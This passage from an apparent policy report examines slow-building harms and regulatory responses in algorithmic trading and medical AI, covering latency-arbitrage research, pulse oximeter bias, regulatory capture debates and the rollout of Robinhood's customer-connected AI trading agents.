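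### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The SEC filed 583 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to the National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of Enforcement’s FY2025 Results* (2026). It filed 456 the next year and 348 in fiscal 2026, a fall of 40% in two years. Actions against public companies fell by 71% in fiscal 2026, according to Randall's *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (2026).

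The SEC obtained orders for $17.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, but the 2025 total includes old judgments and amounts already covered by other cases. EconoTimes' *SEC Reports $1.095 Billion in Fiscal 2026 Ordered Relief* (2026) gives adjusted figures of about $2.7 billion and $860 million. The adjusted drop is still large, but much smaller than the drop in the unadjusted totals.

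The CFTC has cut back further. *CFTC Enforcement Under the Trump Administration* (Asaro, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026) reports 58 actions in fiscal 2024 but only 11 between 20 January 2025 and early April 2026, which is about nine a year. *Reed Presses CFTC Chair on Lack of Enforcement Action*, from the Office of Senator Jack Reed, counts only one new action in 2025 and one in 2026. Asaro and colleagues identify their cases by type and name many of the defendants, so their count is probably more reliable. Reed's office also reports that the enforcement division shrank from 140 people to 105. The pace may have picked up since, as the CFTC announced eight settled orders against unregistered foreign brokers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Bars Eight Individuals From Registration for Two Years* (2026).

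Only one of the 11 actions was for spoofing. The trader paid $200,000 for more than 400 instances, or less than $500 each. Still, the CFTC's new enforcement director included spoofing among the agency's priorities in March 2026.

Both agencies defend bringing fewer cases. The SEC (2026) argued that its previous leaders had chased headlines and high case counts, and that fraud cases can take two years or more to produce results. It singled out 95 actions against firms that failed to keep records of staff messages, and said these had identified no direct harm to investors. Case counts are a poor measure of protection, since one large fraud may matter more than dozens of paperwork failures. But investigators need good records to prove intent, and when a program causes harm slowly, a case about records or supervision may be the only one they can bring before anyone can identify a victim.

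## Harms that built up without an accident

Some harms from algorithmic trading and medical technology began without an event like the Flash Crash. In share trading, the race to react first to public news causes small losses. A pension fund that pays $500 too much on a $10 million trade, for example, will probably never find out. In medicine, pulse oximeters can overstate the blood oxygen of patients with dark skin, diagnostic programs can become less accurate, and doctors may lose skills when software does the work for them.

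### How a faster trader profits from an old price

Suppose a market maker is offering to sell 1,000 shares at $20.01. Share-index futures in Chicago jump, and anyone watching them can work out that the shares are now worth $20.04. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer while several fast trading firms send orders to buy at $20.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, that firm pays $20,010 for shares worth $20,040, and the market maker is $30 worse off.

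Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message arrives. The winner has the same information as the losers, but its message arrives first. Even if every firm had the same equipment, one message would still arrive first, so each firm has a reason to save another fraction of a second. To do so, firms have bought microwave links between cities and space beside the exchanges' computers.

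The market maker has to recover its losses from other customers, which it does by offering everyone slightly worse prices. If it loses $30 to a sniper once for every 100 ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, it needs an extra 30 cents per trade, or 0.03 cents per share.

### What the failed messages revealed

For years nobody could measure the total cost, because ordinary market data leave out orders that lose a race. An order that arrives too late never enters the list of available orders. But the exchange has to tell the sender that the order failed, so the exchange's message records can include both winners and losers.

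The FCA, the UK's trading regulator, used its legal powers to get these messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, analysed 2.2 billion of them, from 43 trading days in 2015, for shares in the 350 largest UK companies. Aquilina and O'Neill worked at the FCA, and Budish is an economist at the University of Chicago. They counted it as a race when at least two traders tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

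The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

Together, the races cost other traders about 0.005% of the value of their trades (half a basis point), which gives the pension fund's $500. The researchers estimated that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. They estimated the total at stake to be about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion a year in shares worldwide.

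The worldwide figure is a rough extrapolation from one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It does not adjust for differences between countries' markets, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies. Budish had helped invent the proposed remedy, so he had some stake in finding a large problem, though the paper reports the low estimates too. Aquilina and colleagues concluded that the cost matters to large investors, but that ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about it.

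The researchers took about three years from receiving the data to producing a first draft, which the FCA published in 2020. As far as they knew, most regulators did not collect such messages. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago exchange CME, notes that the exchange's public data feed still omits the failed attempts.

### Batch auctions and smaller remedies

In 2015 Budish and two colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all possible trades at a single price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* explains that orders within an interval count as simultaneous, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no advantage.

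In the example above, the market maker could cancel its offer at any time before the interval ended. If it did not, the fast firms would have to outbid each other for the 1,000 shares, which would push the price towards $20.04. The interval's length is a compromise, since a very short one still rewards speed and a long one makes investors wait.

Major exchanges had not adopted the idea by January 2024, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024). Several European venues hold periodic auctions, but they run alongside continuous trading, where the races can go on. Exchanges sell the fast connections and data feeds that racing firms need, which gives them a reason to keep the present system.

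US regulators took a smaller step in June 2016, when the SEC (2016) approved a new exchange, IEX, that delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Regulation NMS protected a quotation only if traders could reach it immediately, so the SEC reinterpreted "immediate" to allow very short delays, which its staff set at less than a millisecond. IEX's delay helps because the exchange can reprice certain orders pegged to the market price before a sniper's order gets through. If IEX delayed every message equally, the delay would not change who wins a race.

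The SEC promised that its staff would study the effects of such delays within two years. When the deadline passed, the Wall Street Journal requested the study under public-records law and received 18 heavily redacted pages. Podkul (2018) reported in *SEC Won’t Release ‘Speed Bump’ Study It Promised Two Years Ago* that the agency regarded the study as internal and had no immediate plans to publish it, though even a lobby group for high-frequency traders wanted it released.

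Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, had published a separate study that June, *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu 2018). IEX had moved stocks to exchange trading in alphabetical order by symbol, so Hu could compare stocks that had switched with those that had not. He found that trading costs fell on average, but the evidence on how well prices reflected information was mixed.

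The SEC later rejected a four-millisecond delay that the exchange group Cboe designed to protect market makers from trading at old prices, calling the proposal discriminatory. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists mutual fund groups and the asset manager BlackRock among the opponents, so fast traders were not alone in resisting it.

The SEC's 2022 order competition proposal was meant to reduce another small cost. Brokers send more than 90% of individual investors' orders for immediate trading to a few dealers called wholesalers, who usually fill the orders themselves. The SEC (2022) estimated that the lack of competition cost individual investors $1.5 billion a year, or about one cent per $100 traded. It proposed sending most of these orders through an open auction first, so that other traders could offer a better price. JD Supra's *SEC Proposes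 Rules To Enhance Order Competition* gives the agency's range for the annual savings as $1.12 billion to $2.35 billion. Critics replied that auction bidders might become more cautious and offer worse prices than wholesalers did. The SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The IEX decision may also come to have much less effect. In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that stops exchanges from trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Other markets could then ignore IEX's slightly delayed quotes. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported that changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

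### Whether fast trading saves investors money anyway

A regulator might reasonably hesitate to act against high-frequency firms because they also compete to offer good prices. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* argues that electronic firms replaced most traditional dealers by lowering investors' costs, and warns against poorly designed rules that would handicap those firms.

Canada provides some of the best evidence for this view. In April 2012 it made a change to its regulatory fees that mainly affected high-frequency market makers, who send very many messages. Malinova, Park and Riordan, in *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by 13% across the market, and the effective spread, which measures the gap at the prices traders actually got, widened by 9% for individual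 investors. Costs rose by almost 29% for institutions that traded at once instead of waiting for a better price. The effect on individuals is less certain, because a 2013 draft by Malinova and colleagues had found no change in the cost of individuals' immediate trades.

Market makers avoid snipers by cancelling old quotes, and the Canadian fee made cancelling expensive. The result is good evidence against taxing messages, but it doesn't test batch auctions, which would let market makers keep their fast computers. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading has made markets cheaper overall, though they note that most of the gains seem to have come by the mid-2000s. The six firms that won most races also supplied 42% of the shares that racers took. A small trial of batch auctions in a few shares could have shown whether investors could keep the benefits of electronic trading without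 paying for the race.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can make the reading too high. If a patient's true oxygen level is 87% and the device shows 92%, a nurse may decide the patient doesn't need extra oxygen.

*Pulse Oximeters* (Al-Faruque, 2025) notes that evidence of the problem predates the Covid-19 pandemic. FDA guidance from 2013 recommended testing on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. The agency evidently knew that skin colour could matter, but a test this small can hide the effect. If a device is accurate for eight people and reads three percentage points too high for the other two, its average error is only 0.6 points.

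In December 2020, when hospitals were relying heavily on oximeters to treat Covid-19, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the devices missed low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. They had compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of blood oxygen. The FDA warned the public about the devices' limitations in February 2021.

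The FDA took much longer to issue new testing recommendations, publishing a draft on 7 January 2025, just over four years after the Michigan study. It recommended testing at least 150 people in three skin-tone groups, with at least a quarter of them in each group. Researchers would assign people to groups using both a colour scale and an objective measurement. In April 2026, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) was still marked as a draft that companies should not yet implement.

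Even the final version will not be binding, and it will mainly affect devices that companies submit for review. Hospitals can keep using the oximeters they already own.

### Programs that lose accuracy

A diagnostic program can get worse because doctors change what they do. Suppose a program predicts sepsis partly from whether a doctor has ordered a certain blood test. At first doctors order it only for patients who look seriously ill, and 30% of tested patients have sepsis. The hospital then starts testing everyone who comes to the emergency department, and the share falls to 5%. The program still gives a test order the same weight, so it raises many more false alarms.

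Nobody can say when this kind of decline, often called model drift, first seriously harmed a patient. A single test, such as Michigan's 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model, cannot show whether a model has declined or was weak from the start. Showing decline requires comparable test results from different times, which the FDA does not routinely collect.

In January 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on AI devices that covers performance monitoring (OR Manager, 2025). That September it asked for ways to measure performance in real use, which suggests that it had accepted the problem but did not yet know what to require.

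### Doctors who get out of practice

During a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some AI programs highlight possible growths on the video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors at four Polish centres became worse at finding adenomas without AI after they had started using it.

A study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after each centre introduced the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. That is a drop of 60 patients per 1,000, but its size is very uncertain because the 95% confidence interval, reported by the HMP Global Learning Network, runs from 16 to 105.

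Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, classes the study as observational, meaning the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, or something else may have changed at the centres. The study also did not follow patients to see whether more of them developed cancer. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, interprets a different study as a reassuring sign that doctors can learn from such software.

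If the loss is real, it would matter most when the software is unavailable or fails. Device rules are poorly suited to this problem, because the program may work as promised while the doctor gets worse at working alone. The FDA regulates the product and does not license doctors. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI and compare their results from year to year.

### Knowledge, power and motive

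| Harm | When strong evidence appeared | Who produced it | What US regulators did | Time without a binding remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race for speed | 2015 for one type of trade, 2020 for a whole market | University economists and FCA staff | SEC allowed the IEX delay in 2016 | About 11 years, or 6 from the wider study |
| Oximeter errors | December 2020 | University researchers | FDA warning in 2021, draft guidance in 2025 | At least 5 years 4 months, to April 2026 |
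| Model drift | No clear date | Mostly hospitals and researchers | FDA draft guidance and a request for comments in 2025 | Unknown |
| Loss of skill | August 2025, disputed | Doctors and researchers | No device rule addresses it | 16 months |

Lack of knowledge explains the most about drift, since the FDA cannot set a sensible limit on a decline that nobody measures. It also partly explains why regulators were slow to respond to the race for speed. Before 2020, regulators in several countries had investigated high-frequency trading but could not measure these races across a whole market. But the FCA got the data by requesting it under an existing law, so regulators' ignorance resulted partly from what they chose to collect.

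Lack of authority was a smaller obstacle. The SEC already regulated how exchanges handle orders, and the FDA could recommend better tests for new oximeters. The exception is loss of skill, which neither the regulation of products nor the supervision of doctors covers.

The agencies' motives are harder to judge. The SEC withheld its own staff's study of the IEX delay, and the FDA took four years to draft a better test for a well-known problem. Both agencies had other work and some real scientific disagreements to settle. But neither faced the pressure that follows a crash, when thousands of people learn on the same day that they have lost money. Investors who lose half a basis point are unlikely to demand a rule, while the few firms that win the races have a strong reason to oppose one.

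### Slow harms compared with accidents

The first binding rule after the Flash Crash came within five weeks, while none of the four slow harms has yet led to a binding remedy in the United States. But an accident doesn't guarantee a fast response. Design controls came more than 11 years after the first Therac-25 overdose, which is longer than patients have so far waited for a binding remedy since the Michigan oximeter study.

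The times in the table are measured from strong evidence of harm rather than from the first serious harm, which may have come years earlier, so the slow cases look faster than they would if measured from the first harm. But the comparison is also unfair to regulators, because a trading pause is much simpler to introduce than a new way of running an exchange or a programme for testing software in hundreds of hospitals.

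Four cases are too few to estimate how much longer slow harms take, and they are not a random sample. They were included because someone measured them or at least knew what to look for, so the sample omits slow harms that nobody noticed and any that a regulator corrected quietly. Authorities did punish Practice Fusion for its sponsored alerts, but that case depended on proof of a payment.

The oximeter case is the best evidence that a slow harm can persist even when a regulator knows about it. The harm was serious, the proposed remedy was mostly a larger test, and the FDA could recommend that test without a new law.

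## Industry influence, staffing and the courts

A weak rule can come from industry influence, but also from a narrow statute, a lost lawsuit, a shortage of staff or an election. When a regulator knows about a harm and does little, as with pulse oximeters, critics often conclude that the industry has captured the regulator. That charge is easy to make because almost every rule helps some company.

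### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. Governments can help companies in ways companies can't help themselves, such as by keeping out competitors. The agency that regulated US airlines, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Voters can't study and vote on every question, so a small group with a lot at stake can get its way.

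Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. States tended to allow heavier trucks where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances and so had less to fear. They also did so where more farmers owned trucks and where roads were better. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, a difference that is hard to explain as a way to protect roads. However, a state that simply wanted to prevent damage would be expected to allow heavier trucks on better roads.

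Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out, but it became the standard reference for the idea. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that many later researchers inferred capture just from seeing who gained. They set three requirements for anyone who makes the charge:

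1. Define the public interest in the case, clearly enough that someone else could show the definition to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately acted to bring this about, and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A motive alone does not meet the third requirement. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a strict standard may miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently more common.

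Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it completely. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the rule is still better than nothing. Stigler worried mostly about rules that kept competitors out. Carpenter and Moss see more recent signs of "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. They consider deregulation less likely to count as capture if it comes through elections than if an agency starts it.

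### Source code and the register of trading firms

The campaign against Regulation AT, the CFTC's plan to register automated trading firms and inspect their source code without a subpoena, has an unusually full public record. In June 2016 five trade groups for futures firms, fast traders, hedge funds, derivatives dealers and asset managers sent the agency a joint letter (FIA, FIA PTG, MFA, ISDA and SIFMA AMG, 2016). The groups called the proposed access to code "unprecedented among regulators", according to ISDA's *Industry Groups Urge Focus on Risk Controls in CFTC's Proposed Rule*. They proposed instead that firms keep consistent records of their code and that the CFTC be able to obtain those records by subpoena.

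They also wanted the agency to begin with risk controls on all electronic orders instead of singling out one type of firm, as FIA (2016) reported. The principles the CFTC adopted in 2020 took much the same approach. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) describes them as based on "extensive discussions with FIA members and other market participants". CFTC staff cited a presentation FIA had given the agency the previous October.

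The industry therefore knew what it wanted, pushed for it and got most of it. Whether the public lost anything is less clear, and the answer differs between the source code and the register.

Opposition to the source code plan extended well beyond traders. At a congressional hearing in July 2016, members of both parties questioned why the CFTC needed to obtain code without a subpoena. Giancarlo (2016) argued in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that a subpoena lets the owner contest what the government takes and when. Under the revised plan, both routes required a vote of the commissioners, so he thought the new one would be no faster. He also listed recent data breaches at other agencies and warned that a constitutional challenge would use up the CFTC's limited resources.

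These arguments are reasonable, even though they suited the industry. Legal doubts and political opposition explain the defeat of the source code plan at least as well as capture does. The explanations can also overlap. Carpenter and Moss mention theories in which a regulator wants to serve the public but gives in to threats of legal retaliation. An outsider would find it hard to tell such a regulator from one that has taken legal advice and expects to lose.

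Giancarlo's points about subpoenas and stolen code do not apply to a register of firms. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) instead says the register was dropped because many of the firms did not hold customers' money or act as intermediaries. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, added that the plan wrongly treated automated trading as riskier than other electronic trading. He also objected that its list of required controls dated from 2015 and would have gone out of date as markets grew. That is a good argument against a fixed list of controls, but the CFTC could have dropped the list and kept the register.

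Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the replacement, said it "merely codifies" what exchanges already did. Commissioner Rostin Behnam opposed it and asked how it differed from the status quo. Berkovitz (2020), in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz*, supported putting the new principles out for comment but voted against withdrawing Regulation AT. If even a supporter thought the new rule changed little, the CFTC got little in return for giving up the register.

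Weak capture is a plausible explanation for the loss of the register. But the vote to withdraw was 3 to 2, and control of the commission had changed since the 2016 election. Commissioners who disliked detailed rules might have voted the same way even if no trade group had written to them. The public record doesn't show how much of the result was due to industry pressure and how much to the commissioners' own beliefs.

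### The exchanges' control of the audit trail

The exchanges' control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, the order database that regulators use to watch them, looks like a clearer case. The public interest is easy to define, since investigators needed a complete record of orders quickly, but they waited 14 years after the Flash Crash to get it.

The third requirement is hard to meet, because a charge of capture would need evidence that exchanges delayed the work on purpose. The SEC itself put the exchanges and FINRA in charge, in keeping with a long tradition of self-regulation. Any exchange that preferred less scrutiny would have had a motive to delay, but a motive doesn't prove that it did. The delay may also have innocent explanations, such as the change of contractor.

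The industry was also divided. Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay, and SIFMA (2026), a trade group for brokers, banks and asset managers, supports the SEC's November 2026 proposal to take direct control. The evidence favours the simpler explanation that the SEC chose a design with a built-in conflict of interest. The design meant the SEC did not have to ask Congress for the money, but it left the exchanges with votes on their own surveillance.

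### Regulators who go to work for the industry

Former SEC employees routinely help companies influence the agency's rules and resist its investigations, according to *Dangerous Liaisons*, a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight. Staff who hope for such jobs might go easy on future employers. But they might instead pursue cases harder, because law firms that defend companies want to hire people who have shown skill at prosecuting them.

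deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both ideas on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so counting wins would have revealed little. The researchers instead looked at the damages, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

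SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. The researchers ranked law firms by how often they defended such cases. Damages were 28% higher in cases handled by lawyers who later joined a firm at the 75th percentile than in cases handled by those who joined a firm in the middle of the ranking. Criminal proceedings were also 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive.

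The study also found some signs of favouritism. Some outcomes were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined had many former SEC staff. Lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice did no better or worse than others.

The study could miss lawyers who do a future employer a favour by never bringing a case, because the SEC does not publish the names of companies it investigated but did not charge. The researchers tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy media coverage, which the agency could hardly have ignored. They found no difference in outcomes, but that is only indirect evidence. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, describe the research on whether departing staff weaken SEC enforcement as inconclusive. The evidence is therefore against the simple claim that job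 prospects make trial lawyers lenient, but the study did not cover rule-writing or the agency's leaders.

Tarbert left the CFTC at the end of January 2021, seven months after the vote to withdraw Regulation AT, and became chief legal officer of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in April. According to The TRADE's *Citadel Securities names former CFTC chairman Tarbert chief legal officer*, he replaced a former director of the SEC's trading and markets division. The sequence looks bad, but it does not show that a possible job affected the vote. Tarbert had published detailed reasons, two other commissioners voted with him, and the main objections to Regulation AT dated from well before he became chairman.

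The same caution applies to the FDA's device centre. Its former director, Jeff Shuren, and two other former senior officials launched a venture capital fund in 2026 (Al-Faruque, *This Week at FDA*, 2026). Investors will probably value the officials' knowledge of how the centre works, but showing capture would require connecting the fund to a decision the officials made in office.

A waiting period between jobs would reduce the suspicion, but it could also make recruitment harder. deHaan and colleagues note that if the SEC stopped its lawyers from moving to private practice, it would probably have to pay more or struggle to attract the best ones.

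### Fees from the companies under review

The FDA asked Congress for a fiscal 2027 budget of $7.2 billion, of which $3.9 billion (54%) would come from industry fees, according to Al-Faruque. That share is for the whole agency, including drugs, and the share for devices may differ.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) acknowledges that the fees companies pay give the FDA enough money to review products, but objects that the agency must regularly submit its budgets to those companies, which gives them leverage. Device fees expire unless Congress renews them, and the FDA negotiates the terms with industry beforehand. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists two of these negotiating meetings in March 2026.

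Companies want quick reviews for the fees they pay. An agency that needs the next agreement has a reason to promise speed, although patients may also benefit from it. Fees can also give the agency a reason to keep products under review, because an exempt product brings in no review fee. The FDA's dependence on fees is a reason to check its decisions for bias, but like a motive, it doesn't meet the third requirement by itself.

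### The request to exempt radiology AI

In October 2025 a consulting firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software. The petition covered four types of program that detect or diagnose disease on scans, or prioritize scans for a radiologist to review. Under the proposal, a company that already had one 510(k) clearance could have released further AI tools under the same regulation without a new submission (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2025), but it would have had to monitor its products, disclose more about them and train users.

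In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argued for its proposal on the grounds that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It said that AI assisted with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there, much less than in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, and it blamed regulation for the gap. The proposal also fits Stigler's theory of regulation, because established companies could have skipped review while a newcomer would still have needed a clearance before it could sell anything.

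The FDA received more than 45 comments, and most opposed the exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that it would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to existing ones. The American College of Radiology asked for tighter conditions if the FDA went ahead, including some that would give the agency a better view of the exempted products, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*.

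On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI programs from 510(k) review. Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the agency had checked several years of cleared submissions for one type of program. It had put every submission on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had already won authorisation for a similar product, so earlier authorisation did not reliably predict that a company's next submission would be free of such problems.

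The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a program unsafe. The FDA answered that the correct diagnosis is often unknown when the program gives its result. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether the program was right. The petition would also have let companies decide what monitoring was enough, without giving the FDA a way to assess individual plans.

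The agency turned down a company's request and gave specific reasons, even though it had loosened two policies on software less than three months earlier and so was not opposed to deregulation. This refusal is the best evidence against the claim that industry controls the device centre.

One refusal does not rule out every exemption. In February 2026 the FDA itself proposed to exempt a list of other moderate-risk devices from 510(k) review. The list is subject to public comment and is not final (FDA, 2026). AdvaMed (2026), the device industry's main trade group, fully supported it and asked for more exemptions. Whether an exemption serves the public depends on the device, since reviewing a simple, well-understood product may waste time.

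The January 2026 guidance on wellness products and decision-support software is harder to classify, because capture, legal doubt and political choice all fit the evidence. Policy moved in a direction that companies wanted, and WHOOP had openly resisted the old policy. But a senator and other critics had argued that the FDA's earlier reading of the law went too far, and the new administration favoured lighter regulation. The FDA issued the decision-support revision without asking for comments, so there is less of a record of who pressed for which change.

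### Limits set by Congress and the courts

Some regulatory failures result from limits on an agency's legal power rather than from timidity. The FDA cannot review software that Congress has removed from the definition of a device, and its Pre-Cert pilot stalled partly because the law did not let it treat trusted companies differently. Legal limits also restrain deregulation. The FDA concluded that it could not legally grant the exemption when it refused the radiology petition, according to Al-Faruque.

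The Congressional Research Service reports that some people want the FDA to have new authority over AI devices, while others think existing law is flexible enough. A narrow statute may be the result of lobbying, so a legal limit on an agency's power does not always rule out capture at an earlier stage.

The courts are the best explanation for the end of the SEC's dealer rule, since an SEC captured by the industry would have had little reason to write a rule that made more high-frequency firms register. However, the SEC dropped its appeal after a change of government, so the election probably also helped end the rule.

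Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 made lawsuits against agencies more likely to succeed. One ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, which makes it riskier for the FDA to interpret the decision-support criteria strictly. In the other, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Court held that people the SEC wants to fine for fraud have a right to a jury, which the agency's in-house judges cannot provide. In a letter to Congress about what *Jarkesy* means for the FDA, described by FDA Law Blog, the government appeared to accept that it would not appeal certain rulings against FDA penalties, but maintained that many penalties could still be defended.

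Trade groups bring many of the lawsuits against regulators, so industry can also exert influence through the courts. But a judge who finds that an agency exceeded its powers may be right, so a regulator's defeat in court is not by itself evidence of regulatory capture.

### Elections and staff cuts

In June 2025, under a new chairman, the SEC withdrew 14 proposals left over from the previous administration. They included the plans to auction individual investors' orders and to extend computer-system rules to large brokers. Another proposal would have required brokers and investment advisers to deal with conflicts of interest when they use predictive analytics, for example if an app steered customers towards trades that earned the firm more.

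Many firms had opposed these proposals and benefited when the SEC dropped them. But the change followed an election won by a party that had promised less regulation, which makes capture a less likely explanation in Carpenter and Moss's view. Few voters probably had order auctions in mind, so the election gave only a loose mandate for dropping the proposals. The evidence still favours a political choice over capture, unless it can be shown that firms secured particular withdrawals.

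Staff cuts are another possible cause of weaker regulation. The CFTC's enforcement division lost 25% of its staff, according to Senator Jack Reed's office, while its enforcement actions fell by about 84%, from 58 a year to about nine. If each remaining employee had brought as many cases as before, the CFTC would still have filed about 43 a year. Losing experienced staff may have reduced the number of cases by more than 25%, but most of the fall probably came from a decision to bring fewer cases.

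Huffman and Jindra (2026), in *First Half of FY26 SEC Enforcement Activity*, also found that SEC enforcement continued to slow. Case counts alone cannot show how much of the slowdown comes from lost staff and how much from new priorities.

The recent cuts cannot explain older failures. The CFTC abandoned its register in 2020, and the audit trail was complete by 2024. Staff shortages may help explain why the FDA had not finished its oximeter guidance by April 2026, but the agency had already taken four years to produce the draft.

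### When companies ask for rules

Companies sometimes support stronger regulation. FIA's president said its members supported stronger risk controls even as they fought the source code plan, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. This required little change from firms that already had such controls, as many did according to FIA's own surveys. But the industry's preferred rule also benefited the public, because it applied controls to every electronic order and so covered small firms that Regulation AT would have left out.

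AI companies have made similar requests. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license AI work above a certain level of capability, and Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme. The AI Now Institute asks whether such a scheme would bring stronger scrutiny or favour existing companies. It could do both if it required tests that caught dangerous products but that only a few large companies could afford. Those tests would keep out competitors, as Stigler predicted. A regulator could reduce that problem by paying for small applicants' tests, or by requiring less of systems that can do less harm.

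## AI agents under today's trading and device rules

An AI agent that buys shares sends its orders through a regulated broker, and an agent that treats patients may be a medical device. Existing rules therefore reach both, though neither set was written for agents. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers' own agents trade for them. In August the FDA asked the public how it should regulate medical devices built on generative AI, including agents. Trading agents are already in use, but the FDA has not yet reviewed a clinical agent.

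### How a customer's agent trades

Robinhood (2026) launched the service on 27 May. A customer connects an agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems operate other companies' software. Robinhood gives the agent a fixed list of commands. An early version of the list, in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, has commands to look up balances and prices and to simulate, place and cancel orders.

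Suppose a customer has $50,000 at Robinhood and moves $2,000 of it into a separate account for the agent. The customer then gives the agent one of Robinhood's sample instructions, to buy $100 of a certain stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day.

1. The agent requests the current price and the previous closing price.
2. If the share has fallen far enough, the agent can simulate a $100 order, and Robinhood returns any warnings.
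3. The agent shows the order to the customer, unless the customer has told it to trade without approval.
4. The agent places the order, and Robinhood sends an alert to the customer's phone.

After 20 purchases the agent has spent the $2,000, and it cannot trade with the other $48,000. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can see the account numbers, balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once those data reach the AI company, that company's terms govern them. Robinhood was more cautious with its credit card for agents, since by default an agent with the card sees no other account information.

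Customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they had opened more than 150,000 by late September, and that agents were transacting nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes many requests for information as well as trades. Some customers use their agents mainly for research.

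In late September, Robinhood started offering its own agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. The agents run inside its app on models from OpenAI or Anthropic and need no technical setup. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. eToro, Coinbase and other firms also let customers connect outside agents.

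### Controls on the orders

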